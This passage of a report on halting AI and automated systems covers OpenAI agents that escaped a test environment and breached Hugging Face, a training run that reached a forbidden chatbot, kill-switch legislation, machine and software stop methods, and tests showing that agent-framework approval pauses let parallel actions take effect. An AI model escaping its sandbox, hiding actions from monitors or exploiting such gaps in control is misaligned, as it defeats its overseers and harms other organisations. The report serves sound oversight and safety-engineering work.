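The 30 minutes start only once the alert has been raised. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of discovering concerning activity, so an hour may pass before anyone has to pause anything. The Atlassian script would have finished its deletions within the first half-hour.

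Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes how OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from the July incident through its new monitoring system. In the replay, the system alerted staff about 30 minutes after the agents left their test environment, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. If the team had followed the one-hour rule, it would have had over 29 hours to spare. But OpenAI ran this test on an incident it already understood, and a replay cannot show how people would have handled the alert.

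The response to a real alert on 20 September was less encouraging. A model in training had contacted an outside chatbot that it should not have been able to reach. According to DonanımHaber's *Durum ciddi*, a Turkish report on the incident, the monitoring system raised a highest-priority alert at 10:02, and a person acknowledged it at 10:05. The run continued until 12:34, about two hours after the 30 minutes had expired.

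Srugim's *OpenAI עצרה אימונים לאחר שסוכן AI 'ברח' מהמעבדה*, an Israeli report, adds that an automatic mechanism for halting suspicious training runs did not work as expected, so the run continued until an employee stopped it manually. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, from Romania, reports that OpenAI revised its response procedures because of the delay. A drill might have exposed the problem earlier. The rule sets out what people should do after receiving an alert, but it does not itself stop anything if they fail to do it.

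In a technical report published in August, OpenAI said it was working on a way to close part of that gap by ending evaluations automatically if the people it paged did not respond within a short period. The stop would then go ahead unless somebody objected, instead of waiting for confirmation. This would not necessarily have helped on 20 September, when somebody acknowledged the alert after three minutes. If an acknowledgement is enough to cancel the timer, the timer only helps when nobody responds. To cover an engineer who responds but hesitates to stop the evaluation, it would have to keep running until somebody had shown that the alarm was false.

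It is unclear whether that automatic stop is in use. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that in November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central service that can halt any connected research job within 35 seconds of an order to stop. Each time a job needs output from a model, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* adds that the model monitoring a training run can order a stop, so OpenAI no longer always has to wait for a person to do so. Neither account mentions a timer for unanswered alerts.

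If Control Room fails, the software treats the failure as an order to stop and refuses all requests until the service recovers. This prevents an attacker from running a job outside its control by disabling the service, but one fault could halt research across the company. The Insider reports that this already applied to research on the most advanced models in November and that OpenAI was about to extend it to the rest.

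The 35 seconds begin only when a person or the monitor gives the order to stop. On 20 September, the run ended two and a half hours after the alert, so a faster way of stopping would have helped only if the order had also come sooner.

### When a government gives the order

A company may have reasons to keep a dangerous system running, such as customers who depend on it or competitors who are close behind. Some lawmakers therefore want an outside authority to have the power to stop it. The most direct American proposal is H.R. 9917, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced in July.

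The bill covers a system only if the computing power used to develop it costs more than $100 million at American cloud prices and the company offering it to others earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The bill exempts companies that run or offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. The Department of Homeland Security would update the definitions every year.

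The department would have to require covered companies to maintain the ability to stop a model from producing output, cut off all or selected users, and shut the system down. It would also have to consider requiring milder measures, which companies would match to the severity and urgency of the risk. They could slow the system, disable one of its capabilities, suspend it, or move the work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. Having these options makes it easier to order a stop, because an official who can only shut everything down may hesitate if hospitals or power companies rely on the system.

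The secretary of homeland security could order a company to act after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Covered incidents include unintended behaviour by the system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage, interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, and a system hiding its actions from a monitor. They also include a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

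A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but it would have to obey the order in the meantime. If the secretary did not decide within five days, the request would count as refused and the order would stay in force. The company could also ask a federal appeals court to review the order.

The bill sets fines of up to $2 million a day for violations and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The smallest company it covers earns about $1.4 million a day from its system, so defying an order would make no financial sense. A company that earned $50 billion a year from its system would take in about $137 million a day, and the maximum fine would be about 15% of that.

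### Incidents that begin in a test

The bill excludes anything that happens within "red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses) or other structured testing". Developers need this exclusion because a good test tries to make a model misbehave, and they would run fewer tests if any misbehavior they provoked could lead to a shutdown order.

However, the July breach began in such a test, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out. The article adds that the breach involved a model OpenAI had not released, while the bill covers systems that companies offer to others. The department could argue that a break-in at another company is no longer part of a test. It could also note that GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller role, was on the market. It is unclear whether a court would agree. Congress could settle the matter by excluding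 only incidents whose effects stay inside the test environment.

Even with a clear right to intervene, the government might have acted too late. OpenAI did not link its agents to the breach until a week after the breach ended, and the government could hardly have known sooner. The bill gives companies 15 days to report an incident. If that period had started with the alert of 27 June, the deadline would have been 12 July, the day after the breach began.

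A government order is better suited to harm that goes on for days, or to a company that knows about a danger and refuses to act. The rival Frontier Act would let the commerce secretary act earlier. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". That power could prevent harm, but officials would have to judge a danger before it materialized, so false trips would be more likely.

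### The stop requirement in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act gives the people who oversee a high-risk AI system in use the power to stop it. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or assess whether someone should get a loan. Under Article 14, the developer must build the system so that its overseer can intervene or use "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" to halt it in a safe state. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

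Under Article 14, a person orders the stop, but the article has no provision for what should happen if that person fails to respond. An employer could have a working stop button and a trained overseer, and a faulty screening program could still reject applicants all weekend because the overseer was at home. An automatic stop would not depend on the overseer's response, but Article 14 does not require one.

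The requirement was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, amendments known as the Digital Omnibus took effect and postponed it to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The National Law Review reports the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

### The dispute over the American bill

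Supporters of H.R. 9917 argue that AI systems now take actions as well as answer questions, so somebody must be able to halt them. Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) presents the bill as a measure for systems that can cause catastrophic harm. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option* reports that in October, Lieu and the Republican congressman Brett Guthrie rejected a general slowdown of AI development but supported a required kill switch. Guthrie argued that China would not join a pause. Lieu favors the bill because it would not dictate how companies build their models.

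This case is strongest on the duty to maintain a working stop. OpenAI took days to shut down every version of the models behind the July breach, and it began building company-wide tools for halting evaluations only afterwards. A legal requirement could push other companies to build such tools before they need them.

In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, says the government is very unlikely to be able to use the bill quickly enough against cyber intrusions. The July timeline supports his point about emergency orders, but it doesn't weaken the case for requiring companies to have their own way to stop their systems.

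Thierer also expects companies to treat the legal requirement as sufficient and stop competing to be safer. That could happen, especially if the rules only require a company to say that it has a kill switch, but it is less likely if inspectors ask for a demonstration. The bill provides for audits and inspections to confirm that a company has carried out an order, but these take place after the switch was needed.

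He also worries that a government able to switch off a widely used source of information could use that power against speech it dislikes. Reason cites a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch", which its backers abandoned partly over fears for free speech and partly because it could have created a single point of failure. Under H.R. 9917, the company would carry out the order, so the government would have no switch of its own, and a court could review the order. But the order would stay in force while the company challenged it, and a few days offline could matter a great deal just before an election.

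Thierer adds that American law does not govern Chinese systems, so the bill could put American developers at a disadvantage. The revenue test spares small companies, and maintaining a stop mechanism would probably cost little for a business earning $500 million from one system. An unjustified shutdown would cost far more, so the competitive risk depends mainly on how often officials would use the power.

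In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Lawfare, 2026), Frazier warns that it remains dangerously unclear who would trigger an AI kill switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified. H.R. 9917 names the secretary of homeland security as the person who would give the order and lists the actions the secretary may order, from suspending a single account to shutting down the whole system.

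The bill is much vaguer about when a stop is justified. Its definition of losing control begins with a system pursuing a goal that nobody intended. That might include a customer-service bot that improves its score by closing complaints without resolving them. The secretary's response would have to be proportionate, which should rule out a shutdown over a few complaints, but the bill sets no threshold for less clear cases. Companies could not tell in advance which failures might bring an order, and an official deciding under pressure would have little guidance.

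H.R. 9917 was still before the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu, the newly elected chair of the House Democratic Caucus, wanted Congress to pass it before its term ended. If the bill has not become law when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

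## What a stop does to work in progress, and how work restarts

A stop usually interrupts work in progress. A crane may be holding a load, or an automated job may have closed a customer's account but not yet cancelled her subscription. How the system stops determines what happens to the unfinished work, and a badly chosen stop can do more damage than the fault that prompted it.

### The three stop categories for machines

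IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, divides stops into three categories.

| Category | How the machine stops | Power to the moving parts afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The power goes off at once, and the parts coast or a brake stops them | Off |
| 1 | The machine slows down under control, then the power goes off | Off |
| 2 | The machine slows down under control | On |

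ISO allows only categories 0 and 1 for emergency stops, and leaves the choice between them to the designer's risk assessment. Category 2 leaves the motor powered, which suits ordinary pauses, such as a robot arm holding its position between two tasks. But with the power on, a control fault or stray command could move the arm again after someone has pressed the emergency stop and reached inside.

Category 0 is the simplest stop because it doesn't rely on the controls, which may be what went wrong, but it can be dangerous when the machine is holding something up. A robot that lifts engines into cars has a vertical axis, the part that moves up and down with the load. *Gravity-loaded axes* (2021), guidance from Germany's social accident insurers (DGUV), says the brake inside the motor is usually all that holds such an axis at a standstill. If wear or oil has weakened that brake, the load can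 sink or fall. *E-Stop*, a guide from the sensor manufacturer Leuze, adds that an axis with no brake can drop even after somebody has safely shut off its compressed air.

Even a good brake takes time to close. If a load is descending at one metre per second when the power goes off, and the brake needs a tenth of a second to close, the load may fall freely for that long. It would drop about 15 centimetres and nearly double its speed, so the brake would have to absorb almost four times as much energy. In a category 1 stop, the motor slows the load first, and the brake only has to hold it. DGUV prefers category 1 for these machines, partly because it reduces wear on the brakes. A brake may pass a test on a stationary load even though it has become slower at stopping a moving one.

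The motor cannot replace the brake, though. Industrial Technology's *Intelligent monitoring of brakes for vertical axes* explains that reliable drives can stop a falling load even during a power failure, but cannot hold it there without power. Designers therefore use brakes that springs close as soon as the power fails. The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires lifting machinery to keep its loads from falling freely even if power fails completely.

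ISO notes that a magnetic chuck, which grips a workpiece by magnetism, may also have to stay on during an emergency stop, because a spinning workpiece could fly out if the chuck lost power.

An emergency stop therefore doesn't make a machine safe to repair. HSE's *Machine operator killed whilst clearing blockage from a mail wrapping machine* describes a British worker who pressed the emergency stop, lifted a guard and reached into an open panel to free some packages. He touched exposed wires on a transformer that still had power, and the shock killed him. Before anyone works inside a machine, they need to disconnect it from all its energy sources and lock the switches so that nobody can reconnect it.

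### Killing a program or letting it finish

Software also has abrupt and controlled stops. The most important factor is whether an action has reached its commit point, after which the program that took it can no longer withdraw it. An action in flight has started but has not yet reached that point.

*Shutting Down the Server*, a page in the manual for the PostgreSQL database, describes three ways to stop it. A "smart" shutdown refuses new connections and waits for existing users to finish. A "fast" shutdown cancels unfinished work and exits cleanly. An "immediate" shutdown signals the database's processes to exit without the usual cleanup, and kills any still running after five seconds. After an immediate shutdown, the database has to repair itself from a log of recent changes when it next starts.

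The immediate shutdown resembles a category 0 stop, and the fast shutdown resembles a category 1 stop. The smart shutdown is the gentlest, but it can't stop a faulty job that is already connected, because the database waits for that job to finish.

A controlled stop can also have a time limit. Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many computers, first signals a program to stop, then kills it if it is still running after 30 seconds by default. This delay lets the program complete open requests, but it also gives a faulty program time to do more harm. At its average pace, the Atlassian script would have deleted 19 more sites in 30 seconds.

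Killing only part of a program can be worse than killing all of it. A Java program can run several sequences of instructions, called threads, at the same time. A thread that is changing shared data usually holds a lock, which keeps other threads away from the data until the change is complete. Java once had a command that stopped a thread at any point and released its locks, so other threads could use data that was only partly changed.

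OpenJDK's *Java Thread Primitive Deprecation* (2024) explains why Java's developers removed the ability of one thread to stop another. A thread stopped partway through a change could leave half-changed data for other threads to read and use. It gave no warning, and the damage might not show until hours or days later. Programmers could not realistically repair the data after each stop, because a stop could arrive at almost any instruction, and a second one could interrupt the repair.

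OpenJDK recommends setting a flag that the thread checks regularly, so that it can stop when its data is consistent. For the account job, that would be after each account. A flag does nothing if the thread never checks it, so the operator still needs a way to kill the whole program.

### What each kind of stop leaves behind

An operator can also pause a program and save its state, undo the steps it has completed, or revoke its credentials (the passwords or keys that give it access to other systems). The table compares these options with killing a program or letting it finish. A child process is a program that another program has started.

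| Way of stopping | Actions in flight | Locks | Half-written records | Child processes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kill the process | Break off at any point, but requests already sent may still take effect | A database releases them once it detects the lost connection, but lock files may remain | A database discards them, but ordinary files stay incomplete | May keep running |
| Refuse new work and finish the old | Finish normally | The program releases them as it finishes | None, unless time runs out | Finish too, if the program waits for them |
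| Pause and save state | Finish the current step or wait | Block other programs if the paused one keeps them | None, if the pause comes between records | Need a pause of their own |
| Undo completed steps | Must finish or fail before the undoing starts | The undoing needs new ones | The undoing must correct them too | Must stop first, or they may repeat the work |
| Revoke credentials | May finish if the other system has already accepted them | May remain while a session is open | Stay incomplete if the next step needs access | Lose access only if they use the same credentials |

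Stopping a program can leave its child processes running. The PostgreSQL manual warns that forcibly killing the main process prevents it from passing the stop signal to its child processes, so an operator may have to find and kill them by hand. Likewise, a long-running script started by an AI agent may keep running after the agent stops.

Pausing a program lets it continue later from where it left off, but the saved state may contain the fault. On the night of the wrong dates, the account job might have listed all the accounts to close before closing the first one. If somebody paused it, corrected the date field and let it continue, it would keep closing accounts from the old list, so it should instead discard the list and start again.

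Revoking credentials can stop a program that nobody can reach directly, but it may not take effect immediately. Many systems issue access keys that expire after a set period. If a key is valid for an hour and the receiving system checks only the expiry time, the program may continue for up to an hour after revocation. Revocation can also leave the program unable to clean up.

### A payment run that stops between debit and credit

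A company might use a program to pay 1,000 employees $3,000 each. For each payment, the program debits the company's account and then credits the employee's. Someone kills the program after it has paid 412 employees and debited the company for the 413th, but before it has credited her. The company's balance has fallen by $1,239,000, but the employees have received only $1,236,000.

The correct response is to complete the missing credit and then continue with number 414, which is possible only if the program has kept a record of each step. Choosing a restart point is not enough by itself. Starting from the beginning pays 412 people twice. Starting at 413 takes another $3,000 from the company, and the first $3,000 is still missing. Starting at 414 without that credit leaves one employee unpaid.

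If both accounts are in one database, the program can avoid the problem by grouping the debit and the credit into a transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all. If the program stops between the two steps, the database cancels the debit, and the program can safely restart at 413. The commit point is when the database accepts both changes together. PostgreSQL's documentation gives a similar example, a $100 transfer from Alice to Bob.

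A transaction in the company's database cannot include the deposit to an employee's account at another bank. If the program sends the payment and stops before a reply arrives, the payment may or may not have gone through. To make a restart safe, the program should give every payment a unique number and save that number before sending the payment. It can then resend the payment under the same number if the other bank ignores duplicates. Otherwise, somebody has to ask the bank whether the payment went through before trying again.

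If the program instead refused new work but finished what it had started, the employee would get her money from payment 413. Pausing between the two steps would delay the payment. Revoking the program's credentials at that point would be the worst choice, because the program could then neither complete the payment nor return the money. A second program with permission only to complete or refund existing payments could settle it.

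Undoing the run is also possible, but it takes more than restoring an old copy of the data. In *Sagas*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed dividing a long job into a series of short transactions. If the job cannot finish, the system runs "compensating" transactions to amend the completed part. In the payment run, a refund would compensate for a debit.

*A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* points out that compensation may not return everything to its earlier state. Other transactions may already have relied on the one being undone, and compensation aims to leave those intact. If an employee who was paid twice has spent the extra $3,000, taking it back may push her account below zero and make her next rent payment fail. Some actions, such as sending an email, cannot be reversed, and the best available compensation is a correction.

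### When the safe state is a reduced mode of operation

An aircraft in flight cannot simply stop. If its autopilot fails, the usual safe state is flight under a pilot's control. A drone might instead circle, return to its starting point or land at the nearest suitable place. An automated car in fast traffic may be safer slowing down and pulling over than braking to a halt in its lane.

The safe state can also change during an operation. Early in a take-off, a crew can respond to an engine failure by braking. Above a certain speed, too little runway remains to stop, and the crew has to take off with the engines that still work. A stop system that always cut the thrust when an engine failed would be safe only below that speed.

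A reduced mode also affects the abort threshold because it takes time and energy. If a drone needs six minutes to reach a landing site and land, its low-battery abort must trigger while it still has more than six minutes of power.

The reduced mode should depend as little as possible on whatever has failed. For example, returning to the starting point is a poor response to a broken navigation system if the drone needs that system to get there. Landing straight down might be safer, unless there is a crowd below. Designers therefore often need several reduced modes for different faults.

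Software that people rely on may need a reduced mode as well. A hospital that stops a faulty program from changing patient records can still let doctors read them. It can also pass an AI assistant's unanswered patient messages to nurses, if enough are on duty to answer them.

### How much to stop

An operator may be able to stop a single request, a user's session, one AI agent or the whole service. PostgreSQL, for example, can end one session while the others continue. The right choice depends on how far the fault extends, which is often unclear when the alarm goes off.

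If the stop is too narrow, the harm can continue elsewhere, as it would if the company halted the account job but not the erasure job. The European Union requires linked machines to have stop controls that can also halt related equipment if leaving it running would be dangerous. A stop that is too broad interrupts work that was running properly, leaves more unfinished actions to sort out and may cut off people who depend on the service.

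The earlier rule for comparing the costs of false and missed trips can help with this choice. For example, a company might have 200 AI agents that each do $50 of useful work an hour. One starts issuing refunds to the wrong customers, and finding the cause will take two hours. Stopping that agent costs $100 in lost work, while stopping them all costs $20,000. If the cause is an instruction that all the agents share, the other 199 could do $500,000 of damage in the meantime. The broad stop costs an extra $19,900, so it is worth it if the chance of a shared cause exceeds about 4%.

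A second faulty agent soon after the first would make that chance much higher, because two agents would rarely fail so close together without a shared cause. If an agent develops a fault of its own once in 10,000 hours, the chance that any of the other 199 does so within the next hour is about 2%. The company could therefore begin with a narrow stop and widen it automatically after a second failure, as long as the damage in between is tolerable.

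Whoever orders a stop also needs to know how much it will stop. Leuze advises that an emergency stop button should, where appropriate, act on everything visible from where it is mounted. A button that covers less must carry a marking, but Leuze complains that the ISO standard does not clearly specify how that marking should look. A software command called "stop agent" is similarly unclear about its scope if it leaves the agent's child processes running.

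### Latches and resets

A stopped machine must not restart just because someone releases the button, so a latch keeps the stop in force until a person deliberately resets it. The 2006 edition of ISO's emergency stop standard, since replaced, required mechanical latching and manual resets. A person had to reset each activated device separately, at its own location.

This brings the person close to the possible cause of the stop. Some long machines have a stop rope that workers can pull from anywhere along the machine. For these machines, ISO recommended placing the reset where the whole rope was visible, and required the instructions to tell users to inspect the machine along the full length of the rope before resetting it.

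The reset must not start the machine. It only permits a start, which the operator must then trigger with a separate control. Otherwise, someone who only wanted to clear a warning light could set the machine moving while a colleague was inside. The European Union has the same rule for emergency stops, and also requires that a machine not start unexpectedly when its power returns. Its rules allow automatic machines to restart without a person after other stoppages if this creates no danger.

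BFFF's *Fatal Accident Involving a Depalletiser* (2015) reports the death of a worker in a machine that unloads pallets. The prosecuting inspector said that the company had no robust system to control entry to the machine or prevent a restart while someone was in the danger zone. The company pleaded guilty to safety failings and was fined £180,000. Someone who cannot see inside such a machine can still reset a latched emergency stop, so preventing this kind of accident also requires a way to detect people in the danger zone or a lock that only they can remove.

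Software often lacks a latch to keep it stopped. If an engineer kills the nightly account job, the scheduler will start it again the next night with the same fault. Kubernetes stops counting a program as available once its shutdown begins, so a controller set to keep three copies running will start a replacement. To make the stop last, the engineer must also change the number of copies the controller is set to run. A simple latch for the account job would be a "stopped" entry in the database that the job checks before every run. The entry should survive a reboot, and the job should not have permission to delete it.

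### The software circuit breaker

A software circuit breaker sits between a program and a service it calls. It stops the calls when too many fail, and later resets itself. Its states take their names from electrical circuits, so "closed" means calls can pass.

If an online shop calls a payment service 100 times a second and the service stops responding, each call might wait ten seconds before giving up. About 1,000 calls would then be waiting at any moment and could use up the connections that the rest of the shop needs. A circuit breaker might deal with this in three states:

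- **Closed:** Calls pass normally. After five failures in a row, the breaker opens.
- **Open:** The breaker refuses every call at once for 30 seconds, so nothing has to wait.
- **Half-open:** The breaker lets one trial call through. If it succeeds, the breaker closes, and if it fails, the breaker opens for another 30 seconds.

One successful trial call is weak evidence that the service has recovered. If the service is still failing half of all calls, a single trial will close the circuit breaker half the time. Requiring three successes in a row reduces this to one time in eight. Increasing the traffic gradually also helps, because a service that can handle one call may fail again under 100 a second.

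An automatic reset is reasonable when the fault is likely to be temporary, a trial does little harm and the program can detect whether the trial succeeded. The account job doesn't meet the last condition. Every wrongful closure ran without a technical error, so a trial closure would too, and the breaker would let the job continue. This kind of fault needs a latch and a person who can check whether the results are right.

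### What to find out before work resumes

Before restarting work, engineers need to check that everything has stopped. According to the Kubernetes documentation, a forced deletion removes a program from the system's records without waiting for confirmation that it has ended, and the program may keep running indefinitely. If an engineer trusts the records and starts a new copy, two copies may work on the same accounts.

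Next, somebody has to work out which actions finished, which failed and which have an unknown outcome. In the account job, the company should reopen the 400 wrongly closed accounts before it runs the erasure job again. It also needs to understand what went wrong before it restarts. OpenAI resumed its evaluations on 7 July without fully understanding what had gone wrong. If the company decides that the trip was false, it should have evidence, such as login records showing that every closed account was dormant.

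When the company believes it has fixed the fault, it can restart with a small batch and check the results by hand. If the fault that made 400 of the 700 closures wrong were still present, checking five random closures would find at least one mistake about 99% of the time.

Smaller faults are much harder to find this way. If 1% of closures were wrong, checking 20 of them would miss the fault about 82% of the time, and the company would need to check about 300 to have a 95% chance of finding it. The company may do better to restart with a lower abort threshold and keep the erasure job off for a few more days, so that it can still reverse any mistakes.

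## Where the stop sits relative to the work

Before the company restarts the account job with a lower abort threshold, it has to decide where to put the check. The check could go in the scheduler that starts the job, in the job's own code, in the customer database, in a separate monitoring program or in the system that issues the job's password. The threshold can be the same in all five places, but the check's position determines what the stop can detect, what it can prevent and what can disable it.

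### Before the job starts

A check before a job starts can prevent all of the harm. The scheduler could compare the job's list of accounts with the login records and block the job if more than a few owners had logged in recently. On the night of the wrong dates, this check would have found 400 such owners, and the job would not have closed any accounts.

However, the check covers only the plan. If the job makes its list at 10 p.m. and reaches the last account at 2 a.m., a customer who logs in at midnight can still lose her account. The check also can't detect a fault that develops during the run, such as a lost connection that freezes the job.

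People can easily bypass this kind of check by accident. For example, an engineer who runs the script by hand from a laptop skips a check built into the scheduler. The check may also test the wrong thing, as when Atlassian's reviewers approved a script without checking what its identifiers referred to.

### Inside the loop

When a job closes accounts one at a time, a programmer can add a line that counts the closures and quits at the limit. This takes little work, can use any data the program has, and stops the job between accounts, when no record is half-written.

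Like a stop flag, the check does nothing if the program never reaches it, for instance because it is waiting for a reply from the database. If a programmer later speeds up the job by closing every account with a single database command, the counter will read 700 only after all 700 accounts are closed. Two copies of the job will each count to the limit separately. The counter may also be in the wrong part of the program, which is one reason old code at the trading firm Knight Capital kept sending orders in 2012.

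The stop also shares its code with the job, so the software update that broke the date field could just as easily have broken the counter.

### At a gate before each commit point

A gate can block one action and allow the next, so it can stop the 400 wrong closures and let the 300 correct ones through. For the account job, the natural place for the gate is the database, where a rule applies to the loop, the single large command and commands from the engineer's laptop, as long as none of them runs with permission to override it.

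*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) proposes gates of this kind for AI agents that manage programs on Kubernetes. Ordinary Kubernetes permissions can allow or forbid an agent to change how many copies of a program are running, but they can't allow every number except zero. A rule in the API server, the component that receives requests to change the system, can do this, and it applies even if the agent bypasses the software that normally relays its requests. The example rules also keep agents from changing programs in the area where the agents themselves run, which makes it harder for an agent to tamper with its own controls. The paper doesn't report any measurements of how well the design works.

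A gate can detect only the actions that pass through it. Requiring every action to do so, which Khan (2026) calls "complete mediation" in *Stop Means Stop*, is hard to achieve. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, built a Kubernetes gate that detects attempts to change or connect to something but not attempts to read, so an agent could copy confidential data without the gate detecting it. A gate that checks each action separately can also miss harm that accumulates over several actions, and no gate can recall an action it has already let through.

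The designer has to decide what happens when the gate breaks. Podala Narasimha's example rule refuses the changes it covers, whereas Munirathinam's gate lets changes through so that a fault can't stop the whole system. Refusing makes more sense for closing dormant accounts, which can wait a day. Letting changes through may be better when engineers have to pass the gate to repair an outage.

### In a separate supervising process

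A supervisor is a separate program that monitors another program and can kill it. It can detect problems that the monitored program can't report, such as having frozen, and it can add up the work of several copies of that program.

A stop that relies on periodic checks can respond only to what it measures, and only when it checks. If it checks once a minute, up to a minute's work can go through before it responds. In the Atlassian incident, that would have been about 38 sites. A single command that closes 700 accounts in a few seconds would probably start and finish between two checks.

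The supervisor is also vulnerable to problems in whatever it shares with the job. If both run on one computer and the job uses up the memory, both may crash. If the job has administrator rights, a bug in it could shut down the supervisor. A heartbeat, a regular signal from the supervisor that the job needs in order to keep running, helps with the first problem, but only if the job can still respond when the signals stop.

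### Outside the program: power, network and credentials

An operator can also cut a program's power, disconnect it from the network or revoke its credentials. None of these depends on the program handling a stop command, so they still work when it is unresponsive or when nobody understands what it is doing.

Disconnecting a program from the network, revoking its credentials and cutting the power to its computer all have limits. A disconnected program can keep changing files on its own computer, and revoked credentials may keep working until they expire. Cutting the power stops everything on that computer, including the logging that would have shown which actions had finished, but it doesn't affect copies running elsewhere.

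These stops also receive almost no information about the work. A power switch can't detect whether a closure is right or wrong, so a person or a monitor has to decide when to use it. A forgotten second network connection, a backup battery or a password copied into another file can defeat these stops.

Cutting one known path during an emergency is much easier than looking for all of them. Podala Narasimha therefore recommends that agents begin with no network access and receive only the connections they need, with credentials that soon expire. In this design, the agent can't contact the Kubernetes API server directly. It must send requests through a gateway to other programs, which hold the credentials, so closing the gateway stops the agent from changing the system.

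### Four faults in the account job

The table shows how a stop at each position would handle four faults, assuming the loop has a limit of 500, the supervisor checks once a minute, and the database rule blocks any command that would close an active customer's account.

| Position | The job reads the wrong date field | One command closes 700 accounts, 400 of them wrongly | An engineer runs a faulty second copy by hand | The job freezes and blocks the customer records |
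|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the start | Prevents the run | Prevents the run | Misses it | Misses it |
| In the loop | Stops it after 500 closures | Acts too late | Counts that copy separately | Misses it |
| Gate in the database | Refuses the wrong closures | Refuses the whole command | Refuses the wrong closures | Misses it |
| Supervisor | Stops it within a minute of the limit | Acts too late | Works if it knows about the copy | Kills the job |
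| Credentials | Stops the rest once somebody acts | Acts too late | Works if the copy uses the same login | May leave the records blocked |

The database gate works best, but it can't stop the frozen job because that job no longer makes any requests. The company would therefore gain much more from adding a supervisor than from adding a second gate with the same rule.

### What an approval pause is supposed to do

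It can be hard to tell where a stop sits in software for AI agents. Companies usually build agents on a framework, which is software that calls the AI model and runs tools, such as an email sender, based on the model's output. Many frameworks have an approval gate that pauses the run until a person accepts or rejects a sensitive action. In a single-author preprint from July 2026, Khan tested whether anything takes effect during that pause.

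Khan first set out what an operator would reasonably expect:

- While the run waits for a decision, none of the actions that the pause is meant to control takes effect.
- A rejected action never takes effect.
- An action takes effect only once, even if the run resumes from an earlier point.
- After the framework reports that it has cancelled or timed out a run, nothing more from that run takes effect.

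Framework makers tend to imply these guarantees rather than promise them. LangGraph's documentation, for example, describes a way to "pause graph execution", where the graph is the whole workflow, not just one branch. Khan found no documentation warning that parallel actions continue during an approval pause, but leaves it to the developers to say whether this is a bug or a design choice.

### The tests on six frameworks

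Khan wrote small programs to test these expectations. The programs used no AI model, so the results depended only on the framework. Each program recorded when an action passed its commit point, and Khan decided in advance what would count as a failure.

The six frameworks include both the Python and JavaScript versions of LangGraph. CrewAI asks for human feedback only after a tool has run, so it has no approval gate to test.

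| Framework | Parallel action took effect during the approval pause | Action repeated after the run resumed | Action took effect after cancellation | Action took effect after the time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes | No |
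| CrewAI | No approval gate | Not tested | Yes | Yes, but before the framework reported the timeout |
| LangGraph.js (JavaScript) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All five frameworks with an approval gate let a parallel action take effect while the run was waiting for approval. They run several branches of a workflow at once to save time, and the gate pauses only its own branch. For example, an agent might ask a manager to approve closing an account while another branch emails the customer to say that it has closed. If the manager rejects the closure, the email will already have gone out.

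A faster response from the manager wouldn't help, because in every failed test the parallel action finished before the framework returned control to anyone who could answer the approval request. In a separate demonstration, a real web request arrived about half a second before a scripted rejection.

To check that this wasn't a quirk of a few hand-written tests, Khan generated 1,000 random workflows and ran them on the Python version of LangGraph. Each had between three and eight steps, with one approval gate in a random place. LangGraph runs steps in rounds, and the results depended entirely on the round:

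| Position of the action | Took effect during the pause |
|---|---|
| Parallel to the gate, in the same round | 577 of 577 |
| Parallel to the gate, in a later round | 0 of 331 |
| After the gate on the same branch | 0 of 363 |

The gate did hold back the steps that came after it, so the problem is with actions running in parallel. How serious this is depends on what the operator thinks she has paused. She may not mind that the agent keeps looking up order numbers if she only wanted to approve one refund. But if she believes the whole run has stopped, she may not find out otherwise until a customer replies to an email the agent sent during the pause.

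The results also suggest that LangGraph users would be safer putting the approval in a round of its own and scheduling every consequential action after it. This slows the workflow, because those actions can no longer run alongside the approval request.

### How often agents act in parallel

An approval gate leaks only if the agent attempts another action at the same time as the one that needs approval. Khan gave several AI models ten tasks, 100 times each, and counted how often they requested a consequential action together with a harmless one. GPT-4o did so in 14% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4%. The rates varied greatly between tasks. Llama 3.3 did it in 90% of the usable runs of a clean-up task and in none of the runs of the five simplest tasks.

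Khan then connected four models to LangGraph and ran the three tasks most likely to cause the problem. An action took effect during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs, which were all the runs in which the model had asked for parallel actions. Khan had put the approval on one branch and the consequential action on the other, which makes the perfect match less impressive. The result confirms how the framework works, but gives little evidence of how often companies build their workflows that way.

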